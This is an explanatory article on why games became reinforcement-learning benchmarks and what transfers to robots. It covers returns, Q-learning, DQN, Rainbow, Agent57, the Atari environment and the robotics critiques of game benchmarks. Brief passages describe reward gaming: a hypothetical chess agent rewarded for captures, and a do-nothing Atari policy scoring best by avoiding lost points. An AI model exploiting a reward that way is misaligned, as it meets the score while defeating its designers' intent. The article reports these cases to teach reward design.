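# Why games became the standard tests of reinforcement learning, and what does not carry over to robots

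## What is a reinforcement-learning benchmark, and what would it mean for its lessons to transfer?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour accordingly, whereas a program that learns to label photographs is given correct answers to copy. In the 2010s researchers combined this older idea with deep neural networks and tested the combination mainly on games: Atari 2600 games, the board game Go, and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) lists the last three among the games at which such programs reached or passed human performance.

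A robot faces the same general kind of problem. It must choose a series of actions, each of which changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Whether success at games helps with robots depends largely on what we expect to carry over, and we need some terms to describe that precisely.

### Agent, environment, reward

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot arm. It picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, which today is usually a neural network. A policy can involve chance, so the same observation might lead to one action 70% of the time and to another the rest of the time.

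The standard account of this arrangement is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends as the definitive reference in the field. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A single observation often doesn't contain enough information to serve as the state. For example, one frame of the table-tennis game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that a simple remedy is to treat the last few frames together as the state.

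The reward defines the task, so its designer has to be careful. A chess agent should get its reward for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

### A return worked by hand

An agent that took the largest immediate reward at every step would often do badly, because some good outcomes need an unrewarding move first. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Many tasks break naturally into *episodes*, such as single plays of a game, each followed by a *reset* to a starting state. The usual definition also shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

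G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward that follows the first action and G₀ is the return from the start. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets γ to 0.5 and gives five rewards, −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the episode ends. The quickest way to calculate the returns is to work backwards from the end, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return that follows it.

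| Time step | Next reward | Calculation | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (end) | none | | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 0.5 × 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 + 0.5 × 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 8 | 6 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 + 0.5 × 6 | 2 |

The five rewards add up to 12, or 2 after discounting. The first action earns −1, but it is still worth taking if the alternative is to stand still and earn nothing. If γ were 0, the agent would count only the −1 and stay where it was.

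Practical values of the discount factor γ are much closer to 1. In Murphy's example, an agent earns a single reward of 1 at its goal. With γ at 0.99, the reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to get there and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to get there sooner. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, an agent with a γ of 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead.

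### Two families of method

One family of methods learns the value of actions. The agent keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Once the estimates are good, the agent can choose the available action with the highest value. Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent must also try actions that look inferior, or it would never find out that an estimate was too low. A common approach is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Value learning is less well suited to a robot arm than to a joystick with eighteen possible commands, because a motor voltage can take any value in a range, which leaves no finite list of actions to compare. Murphy adds that the estimates in Q-learning may diverge,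 or never settle, when a neural network or another approximation replaces an exact table of values.

The other family adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a network, and the expected return depends on its weights. The agent plays, estimates from its experience which small change in the weights would raise the expected return, and makes that change. This method, called *policy gradient*, makes actions that led to better returns more probable. It handles continuous actions easily and, for many common kinds of policy, provably converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. However, two episodes under the same policy can produce very different returns, so the estimates are noisy and learning can be slow. *Actor-critic* methods reduce this noise by also learning a value function (the critic), as in the first family, and using it to judge whether an outcome was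 better than expected for the policy (the actor).

Both families, as described so far, are *model-free*, meaning that the agent learns what to do without learning to predict what the environment will do. A *model-based* agent also has a model of the consequences of its actions, either supplied, as with the rules of Go, or learned from experience. It can try out actions in the model before taking them in the environment, which can help it learn a good policy from less experience. This advantage is called *sample efficiency*. Model-free methods may need a great many interactions, which is a much bigger problem when those interactions wear out a gearbox than when each takes a fraction of a millisecond of computing. However, a learned model is never quite right, and a plan built on its mistakes can fail in the real environment.

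### The environment waits

Most research code runs the exchange between agent and environment through a small standard interface. OpenAI Gym set the pattern, and Gymnasium, which the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains, is its successor. Stripped down, the loop looks like this:

```
observation, info = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
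    done = terminated or truncated
```

The introductory example in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide is CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its two actions are to push the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 500 steps.

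Whether an episode is terminated or truncated changes what the agent learns. An episode is terminated when the task itself is over and no further reward is possible, and truncated when time runs out. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race. If the finish line terminates the episode, an agent can do well by crossing it in a state that would lead to a crash a moment later. If the finish only truncates the episode, the learning algorithm counts the rewards that would have followed, and the agent drives more safely but more slowly.

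The line that matters most for robots is the call to `step`, because nothing else moves the simulation forward. While the policy is computing, the pole stays at the same angle, however long the computation takes. The software can also run many identical copies of the environment in parallel, each in its own episode, and collect experience from all of them. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning benchmarks in general as turn-based games, in the sense that the environment changes only when the agent acts, whatever the game on the screen. The physical world keeps changing while the agent decides, so an action can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

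### What makes a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as data and a metric that together represent one or more tasks and that a research community has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four components of prediction benchmarks: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

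Reinforcement learning needs a slightly different list because it usually has no fixed dataset. The agent's own actions determine what data it sees. In place of the dataset, a benchmark has a set of *tasks*, each with its environment, and an *experience budget*, the number of steps the agent may take before its score counts. The third ingredient is the *scoring rule*. In an early example, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied one learning algorithm and one network design, without adjustment, to seven Atari games. Keeping the method fixed made the result a test of the method, since nobody could tune it to each game.

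Benchmarks that look alike can differ greatly in how much training they allow and how they score the agent. Javed and colleagues gave their agent 600,000 steps per game, about five and a half hours at 30 steps a second, which they contrast with the hundreds of millions of frames available in simulation. They scored the agent by its average reward over the whole run, so early failures lowered its score. Scoring only the finished policy would ignore those failures, which is reasonable for a simulated pole but less so for a machine that breaks when it falls.

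### Embodied control

*Embodied control* means choosing a physical machine's movements using readings from sensors on the machine or around it. The textbook example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The actions might be the voltages applied to the motor at each joint, and the observations might be the latest joint angles and velocities. The reward might be 1 for each object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky motion.

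In this scheme the robot's motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment. The chapter draws the boundary at what the agent can change at will, and a policy cannot change how much friction a gear has. Two copies of an Atari emulator are therefore the same environment, but two robots from the same workshop are different environments even if all their parts are the same model, and a single robot becomes a different environment after a month of wear.

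### Three things that could transfer

People who ask whether progress in games transfers to robots may be asking about the trained policies, the algorithms and training systems that produced them, or the conclusions about which methods are better. Each needs its own evidence, and one can transfer without the others.

A trained *policy* transfers if it still performs well in an environment other than the one in which it learned. Testing this means running the same network, with the same weights, in the new environment. Javed and colleagues did this with a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera watches the game on a small screen. Their agents trained for six hours on each of six games. The researchers then tested each policy on the robot that had learned it and on a second robot and joystick of identical build. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong,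 the paddle moved the right way but narrowly missed the ball. The cause was a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and here it was about as small as such a difference can be. The experiment did not measure transfer from a simulator to a robot, which Javed and colleagues expect could involve larger discrepancies.

*Algorithms and training systems* transfer if the same recipe produces a good policy when it starts afresh on the new problem, even if the old weights are useless there. The same experiments are encouraging on this point. The agent learned by estimating action values, with standard components from simulated Atari research, and it improved on all six games in repeated runs that took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. When the researchers moved agents for two of the games to the second robot and let them keep learning,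 performance improved again. The recipe did need some changes, such as sending each action before doing the learning update and giving the network a summary of recent actions. The task was also easy by the standards of robotics, since the agent had eighteen preset joystick commands and the reward appeared on the screen as a printed marker.

*Conclusions about methods* transfer if the method that wins on games also wins on robots, even if the scores differ. The best evidence that rankings can transfer comes from image classification, where the dominant benchmark of the 2010s was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to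 differ from ImageNet in everything except size. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the main network designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is a reason to take rankings more seriously than raw scores, but it does not justify much more than that. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that every step from a benchmark score to a wider claim needs its own assumptions and evidence. The ranking studies went from one set of pictures to another. Going from Atari to a robot arm changes the task, the kind of action, the experience budget and the timing all at once, and any of these could reorder the methods. A method that wins after hundreds of millions of frames may be a poor choice for someone who has five hours. Testing whether rankings transfer would require running several methods on both games and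 robots and comparing the two orders. Javed and colleagues ran only one algorithm, so their results cannot show whether rankings transfer.

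## Why did researchers choose games?

Computer scientists were using games as test problems by 1950, partly because a programmer can describe a game completely, run it as often as necessary and see at once who won. Another reason was that the researchers expected their methods to work on other problems.

### From chess to Atari

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how a general-purpose computer could play the game. He conceded that the question was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that answering it would help solve more significant problems, such as building machines to route telephone calls, translate languages or make strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

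Shannon thought chess was the ideal place to start because its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor too difficult. People also generally believe that good chess requires thinking, so if a program played well, they would have to either accept that a machine can think or narrow their idea of thinking. Chess is also played in discrete steps, which suits a digital computer, whereas a robot arm moves continuously.

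Chess has too many possible games for a program to check them all. A position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one possible game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to estimate how good a position is without playing it out, much as a Q-learning agent estimates the value of an action.

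Shannon's program would have used a fixed formula for those estimates. In 1959, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that improved its own estimates. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel. He preferred a game to "a problem taken from life" because a game has fewer complicating details, and he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left more room to study learning. He also wanted the rules to be definite and known in advance. He admitted that many economically important problems don't meet that condition. A program could in principle learn the rules too, but Samuel thought that could wait. Roboticists can't postpone it so easily, because nobody can give a robot the exact rules of friction and contact.

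Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, combined this approach with a neural network that estimated how the game would end from a given position. After each move, the learning rule shifted that estimate towards the estimate for the next position, or towards the actual result if the game was over. The program chose the moves for both sides, a method now called *self-play*. At first it moved at random, and games could last several thousand moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that after 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board played about as well as his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. A later version with added hand-designed inputs lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Tesauro had built TD-Gammon to explore reinforcement learning, which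 he said had so far produced few practical successes on large real-world problems.

Chess, checkers and backgammon programs each played one game. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software to test whether a single method could play many. The software wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with more than 500 games. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick commands. The reward is usually the change in the score.

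Four years later, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, put the Atari games behind the same interface as Go, small control problems and simulated robots. They hoped to eventually connect the interface to robot hardware too.

### Games that somebody else designed

Bellemare and colleagues gave the fullest argument for using games in research. They argued that if researchers test a supposedly general method on only a few problems, they may tune it to those problems without noticing, and the results won't show how much expert work it would take to apply the method elsewhere. The test tasks should therefore be varied enough to support a claim of generality, each interesting enough to represent situations that might come up in practice, and created by an independent party to avoid experimenter's bias.

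People who design both a method and its test may bias the test toward the method. Bellemare and colleagues pointed to reinforcement learning competitions, where researchers supplied most of the tasks and familiar ones were used repeatedly, such as Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Atari's programmers, by contrast, designed their games to entertain people and had no learning algorithm in mind.

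Researchers had written their own versions of Pong, some of which reduced the game to five or six numbers and ended within a thousand steps. The Atari version shows the agent a full colour image and can easily last 10,000 steps. Its paddle also responds so oddly that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. Bellemare and colleagues considered such quirks an advantage, because real problems are also full of unexpected complexity.

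They also proposed a safeguard, tuning their methods on five games and then testing them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. One method, which tried to pick out the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest. This was the problem the safeguard was meant to catch, but other researchers did not use it consistently. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some researchers had tuned their settings on the whole collection, and some had tuned them separately for each game. Using games that other people designed does little to prevent this.

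It also does not make the games resemble a robot's work. Bellemare and colleagues imagined that researchers would progress from the Atari to newer and more realistic consoles, each one "a natural stepping stone toward general real-world competency". Experiments run entirely inside an emulator cannot test that prediction about transfer.

### What 200 million frames cost

Machado and colleagues give 200 million frames as the standard length of an Atari training run. At the console's 60 frames a second, a person would need 38.6 days of nonstop play to get through that many. Bellemare and colleagues reported that the emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times the console's speed, and a researcher with enough processors can run many copies at once.

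| How the frames are produced | Frames per second | Time for 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| One game at normal speed | 60 | 38.6 days |
| One emulator at full speed | 6,000 | 9.3 hours |
| 100 emulators at full speed | 600,000 | 5.6 minutes |

A physical machine can run only at the speed in the first row. A laboratory can buy more robots, but must then house, supervise and repair them.

The two faster times are lower limits, because they cover only the emulator. The agent also has to choose its actions and update its network, and Machado and colleagues say that 200 million frames require significant computation even at high frame rates. Planning can be even slower. In one set of experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, a search program spent about 15 seconds trying out moves in the emulator before each action. It acted once every five frames, so a five-minute game required 3,600 decisions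 and took some 15 hours to play. This was acceptable only because the game paused while the program searched.

Games gave researchers a supply of experience that anyone with enough computers could extend at will. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's Dota 2 system played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks, about as much as 66,000 copies running non-stop at normal speed. Such training can be expensive, and the same article mentions a reported bill of $35 million for training the latest version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has said that this supply of experience mattered to the company in its early days. In an interview quoted in Digital Trends' *Why do we use games as a benchmark for A.I.?*, he recalled that a small start-up had little access to data from real applications and so had to make its own.

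### Scores and human opponents

Samuel wanted an activity that many people knew, so that they could understand what the program did. He added that playing against humans made the work more interesting and would help convince people who doubted that machines could learn.

Games also let researchers measure a program's skill. Robertie estimated that the first version of TD-Gammon would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game against the best players in the world, while most commercial programs would lose well over one point. Experts can also judge the quality of the moves that led to a result. Robertie found small technical errors in TD-Gammon's endgames, and a few new strategies that he thought were better than what top human players usually did.

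The first human baseline for Atari was much rougher. Bellemare and colleagues averaged five attempts at selected games by a beginner who had never played the console. In the submarine game Seaquest, the beginner scored 156 and the best learning agent scored 665. The researchers warned against reading too much into such numbers, because people bring knowledge from outside the game and often don't try to maximise their score.

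Even an exact score can reward the wrong thing. In Tennis and the basketball game Double Dunk, a policy that did nothing scored higher than the other methods Bellemare and colleagues compared, because it avoided losing points. Anyone watching the screen would see the problem, but a table of results would show only that the policy scored best.

### Which problems do games pose?

Games had to be more than convenient to be worth studying, and their defenders could point to particular games that isolate difficulties found in many other kinds of decisions.

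Backgammon is a good example of *delayed reward*. The result comes only after dozens of moves, and the learner has to work out which of them contributed to it. Tesauro's learning rule spread credit for the result back through the game.

The main difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, is exploration, because rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never finds one. Digital Trends describes how researchers at Uber AI Labs and OpenAI beat all its levels with Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising situations and explores from there. Their emulator could save a situation and reload it at any time. A robot can't save and reload a promising position it reached by luck, although the researchers also report using the algorithm on a difficult robotics problem.

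Seaquest requires planning, because the submarine has to pick up a swimmer and surface before its air runs out. There are 18 possible commands at each of 60 frames per second, so looking one second ahead means considering about 10⁷⁵ sequences. When Bellemare and colleagues allowed a simple search 100,000 simulated steps per frame, it could look about a third of a second ahead, which was enough to dodge an immediate danger but not to plan a rescue.

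Chess and backgammon show both players the whole board. Poker adds *hidden information*, since players act without seeing each other's hands. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and the team game Dota 2 involve *many agents*, so the right action depends on what teammates are likely to do. "The Hanabi Challenge: A New Frontier for AI Research" argues that machines will need this kind of cooperation to work with people.

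A game may contain one of these problems without forcing the agent to solve it. Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, gave VentureBeat the example of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game that involves hidden information and long-term planning. Simple programs have beaten people at it since the 1990s because fast reactions and accurate aim are enough to do well. Brown considers a game a good test only if the skills it demands are harder for machines than for people, which the rules alone don't show. The research project *What does AI's success at game playing tell us?* set out to find which games are good proxies for decisions outside games, and whether the hard parts of a game stay the same when the algorithm changes.

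### Shared software and public matches

Once a benchmark is widely used, its popularity becomes a reason to use it. Bellemare and colleagues released their software and the code for their agents for free. Gym added public scoreboards, and its designers asked users to publish their code and settings so that others could check the results. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) credits Gym with letting researchers test an algorithm on many environments without any work to connect it to them.

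Researchers also kept using the same tests so that they could compare their results with earlier work. Machado and colleagues explain that 200 million frames became the usual training length because it matched the one used for the published results of DQN, the best-known Atari agent. Repeating older experiments was expensive, so researchers had good reason to copy the original conditions instead.

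Public matches drew more attention than most research papers could. Digital Trends reports that 60 million people watched AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that IBM's share price surged after its chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, objected to this, arguing that researchers would be doing something else if the public weren't interested in such milestones, since everyone already knew that enough training situations and a large enough network would produce superhuman play. Mike Cook, a games researcher at Queen Mary University of London, thought their cultural role set games apart as benchmarks. People know chess as a game for clever players, so a computer's victory means something to them. A win at a shooting game means less because they expect a computer to have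 fast reactions.

Tesauro's work on TD-Gammon was useful even without an audience of millions, because it showed him that self-play could rival training on expert games. But the size of the audience a game attracts is a poor guide to which problems matter for robots.

### The objection from robotics

Some roboticists had objected much earlier that games test the easier part of intelligence. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, based this argument on evolution. He noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Nearly all of evolutionary history went into developing creatures that sense their surroundings and move through them. Brooks concluded that sensing and moving were the hard part,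 and that reasoning and language are rather simple once those abilities are in place. He wrote that it would be unfair to deny that an elephant has intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

Evolution's timetable is weak evidence by itself, since engineers may not need as long as evolution did. Brooks considered the possibility that symbols were the crucial invention and that researchers could therefore skip the slow early stages. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbolic reasoning performed worse than his own. His six-legged robot Genghis, which weighed a kilogram, walked over rough ground without any central model of its body. Another of his robots, Herbert, wandered into offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. These robots showed that some useful behaviour needs nothing like a chess program, but not that the same approach would lead to reasoning.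 Brooks admitted that both sides were relying on hope. Traditional researchers had demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in "impoverished domains" and hoped it would extend to messier ones, while his group had demonstrated simple tasks in a messy world and hoped to reach more sophisticated ones.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, used chess to compare reasoning with perception and movement. Carnegie Mellon University, where Hans Moravec worked, had recently produced two computers that played at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move the actual pieces was still complicated and unreliable. Moravec argued that hundreds of millions of years of evolution had made people so good at seeing and moving that they no longer notice the difficulty, while reasoning is a recent skill that people are not very good at in absolute terms. By his rough estimate,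 an average computer of the time roughly matched a person in narrow areas such as chess but was a million times less capable at perception and movement.

Philosophers and computer scientists replied in defense of abstract problems. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, David Kirsh (1991) answered an earlier version of Brooks's case. He granted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts, but doubted that copying an insect's ability to wander and avoid obstacles was the way to higher abilities. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) argued that AI research did not need robots at all. He proposed programs that act inside real software, such as operating systems and databases. These programs cost less to build and test than robots, and let researchers avoid problems he considered hard but peripheral, such as the mechanics of perception and mobility.

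Whether those difficulties are peripheral depends on the goal. Etzioni's reply is good if the goal is to understand planning, and the same reasoning supports using chess and Go. But if the goal is a machine that can clear a table, perception and movement are most of the job, and a benchmark without them leaves out what most needs testing.

The Atari work partly met Brooks's position, because an agent had to find what mattered in the raw screen. Earlier competitions had usually given the agent a neat description, such as the positions of all the objects. Bellemare and colleagues stressed this difference as an advantage of their platform. The work still left out physical movement, since an action was only a command to a program, in which nothing slips or bends.

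Moravec saw a role for simulation. He predicted that robots of the 2020s would rehearse a task many times in a simulated kitchen, learning from each simulated bump of the elbow as if it were real. He also warned that building good simulators would take a large community of patient researchers, because a robot would need to know things like how hard to turn a tap.

### Games for language models

By 2022 some laboratories had lost interest in games. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company was using them less as it turned to language and other fields. Brown still saw a use for games that would require new techniques, such as games involving complex language. Chollet proposed ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, so that a huge supply of practice games does not help.

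Games returned to prominence in 2025 as tests of language models. These models are already trained, mostly on text, before they play, so easily generated frames matter less than they did for Atari agents. Games still keep score without a human judge, people can still follow what is happening, and a long game still requires the model to pursue a goal through thousands of decisions.

In February 2025, Anthropic began broadcasting its model Claude playing Pokémon Red, a role-playing game that takes a new player tens of hours. The battles are turn-based, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the companion game, Pokémon Blue, that May, with help from extra software that supplied information about the map.

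Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for general-purpose language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Specialised chess programs had outclassed every human player for years, but this tournament tested whether a model built for other purposes could keep track of a position and plan ahead. A contest between models also gets harder as the models improve, unlike a fixed set of questions.

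ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning, a complication that Samuel set aside in 1959. These games are closer than chess to a robot's situation in an unfamiliar room, but the actions are still discrete commands, and the game still advances only when the player chooses one.

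## How did agents learn to play Atari, and what did their scores leave out?

The program DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, made Atari the standard test. It learned from little more than the screen and the score. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2013, and a larger version from 2015 became the starting point for most later Atari agents. DQN combines Q-learning, which estimates the return each action will bring, with a neural network that processes images. There was reason to doubt that this would work, because early attempts to apply TD-Gammon's method to chess, Go and checkers had been less successful, and researchers had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge.

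### How DQN learns

DQN shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four, so that its input shows which way things are moving. The agent chooses a command on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, making 15 decisions a second. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for Space Invaders, because the game's lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth frame.

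The network takes the stack of frames and estimates Q(s, a) for each available command. The agent usually picks the command with the highest estimate. In the 2015 version, all of the agent's actions are random at first, and the random share falls to 10% over the first million decisions.

Nobody tells the network what the right values are. It has to construct a *target* for each estimate from the reward it received and its own estimates for the next screen:

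target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum is over all commands a′ available on that screen. DQN uses a discount factor γ of 0.99.

In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the agent moves left and the ball breaks a brick. The network had valued that move at 2.0. DQN counts the brick as a reward of 1, and on the next screen it values the four commands as follows.

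| Command on the next screen | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.2 |
| Fire | 2.1 |
| Right | 1.8 |
| Left | 1.5 |

The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.2 = 3.178, so the old estimate of 2 was too low by 1.178. If the agent kept its estimates in a table and corrected a tenth of the error each time, the new estimate would be about 2.118. DQN instead adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. If the episode had ended with that move, there would be no next screen, and the target would be the reward alone.

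Adjusting the weights to improve the estimate for one screen also changes the estimates for every other screen, which doesn't happen with a table. This can make learning unstable, particularly when the agent trains on its experience in the order it arrives, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and an agent that prefers to move left will collect data mostly from the left of the screen. DQN therefore keeps a *replay buffer* of its last million transitions. After every four decisions, it draws 32 of them at random and learns from those, so each transition is used in about eight updates on average.

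The target is another source of instability, because the network being trained also computes the target. An update that raises one estimate may raise the next target too. The 2015 version computes its targets with a *target network*, a frozen copy of the main network that is refreshed every 10,000 steps. The four values in the table above would come from this copy.

DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1. Scores differ enormously between games, and clipping lets one set of training settings work for all of them, but it also hides how much larger one reward is than another. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN counts a dot and a bonus item both as 1, although the dot is worth 10 points and the bonus item can be worth thousands, according to *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) from Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack.

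### What "human-level" meant

In 2013 DQN beat an expert human player at three of seven Atari games. It averaged 168 points in Breakout, where the human scored 31, but 1,705 in Seaquest, where the human scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues thought the games it did badly at required longer-term strategies.

To combine such different scales, researchers use the *human-normalised score*, which is 0% for a player who presses buttons at random and 100% for the human tester:

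(agent − random) / (human − random)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) lists the raw scores of the 2015 DQN on 49 games. On Breakout, DQN scored 401.2, a human tester 31.8 and random play 1.7. DQN's margin over random play was therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 13.27 times the human's, or 1,327%.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised score |
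|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The Video Pinball figure is so high partly because it is divided by the gap between the human's score and random play, and the human barely beat random play. A few such games can raise the mean far above the median, which is the score of the middle game. DQN's mean over the 49 games was 241%, while its median was 93.5%.

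The human in the formula is a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game, and "superhuman" in the Atari literature nearly always means better than this tester. Many people have played far better. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) replaced the tester's scores with human records. By that standard, the published scores of Rainbow, one of DQN's strongest successors, had a median of 4.2% and beat the record in two games. When Rainbow was re-evaluated under the stricter conditions that Machado and colleagues recommend, its median was 2.6% and it beat the record in one game.

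### From Rainbow to Agent57

Much of the work after 2015 fixed particular weaknesses of DQN. One was that its target used the highest of several value estimates, which tends to be too high because the estimates contain errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if all m actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for Atari's full eighteen. They found overestimation in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the agent's score fell as its estimates rose.

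Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the next command and the frozen copy to estimate its value. If the main network in the Breakout example gave the highest value to "right", the target would use the copy's 1.8 for that command instead of its maximum of 2.2, and would fall from 3.178 to 2.782. With DQN's settings otherwise unchanged, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%.

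*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined Double DQN with five other improvements. The agent replays surprising transitions more often and learns from three successive rewards plus an estimate of later ones. It predicts a range of possible returns, splits the value of each action into the value of the situation and the action's advantage, and explores by adding noise to the network's weights. Rainbow reached a median score of 223% on 57 games, against 79% for DQN, and matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames instead of 200 million. When Hessel and colleagues removed the components one at a time, performance fell most without the extra replay of surprising transitions or the three-step rewards. Removing Double DQN made little difference to the median, possibly because Rainbow's predicted returns were already capped at 10.

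An agent can have a high median score and still fail completely at some games. MuZero, a planning agent, had a mean above 5,600% but did no better than random play at Venture. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) concentrated on such games in *Agent57* and built the first agent to beat the human tester at all 57.

Some of these games are hard because rewards are rare, so Agent57 gives itself a bonus for reaching screens it has not seen before. Skiing is hard because the reward comes only at the end, after the player has raced downhill through gates, with five seconds added for each one missed. With γ at 0.99, an agent looks about 100 decisions ahead, or less than seven seconds. A γ of 0.9999 extends this to about 11 minutes. An earlier agent could beat the tester at Skiing with that setting, but using it in every game made learning very unstable. Agent57 therefore trains 32 policies,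 ranging from a large bonus for new screens and a lower γ to no bonus and a higher γ. A separate rule tries them out and favours whichever currently scores highest.

Agent57 trained on far more experience than DQN did. It outscored the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but on Skiing it took 78 billion, equal to 41 years of nonstop play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that needs much less experience. After 200 million frames, MEME scored higher on Asterix than Agent57 did after 90 billion, though on Alien it reached only a sixth of Agent57's score.

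### Two hours of play

Other researchers limited training time to something closer to the tester's practice time. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play at normal speed. The benchmark leaves out the games that need the most exploration.

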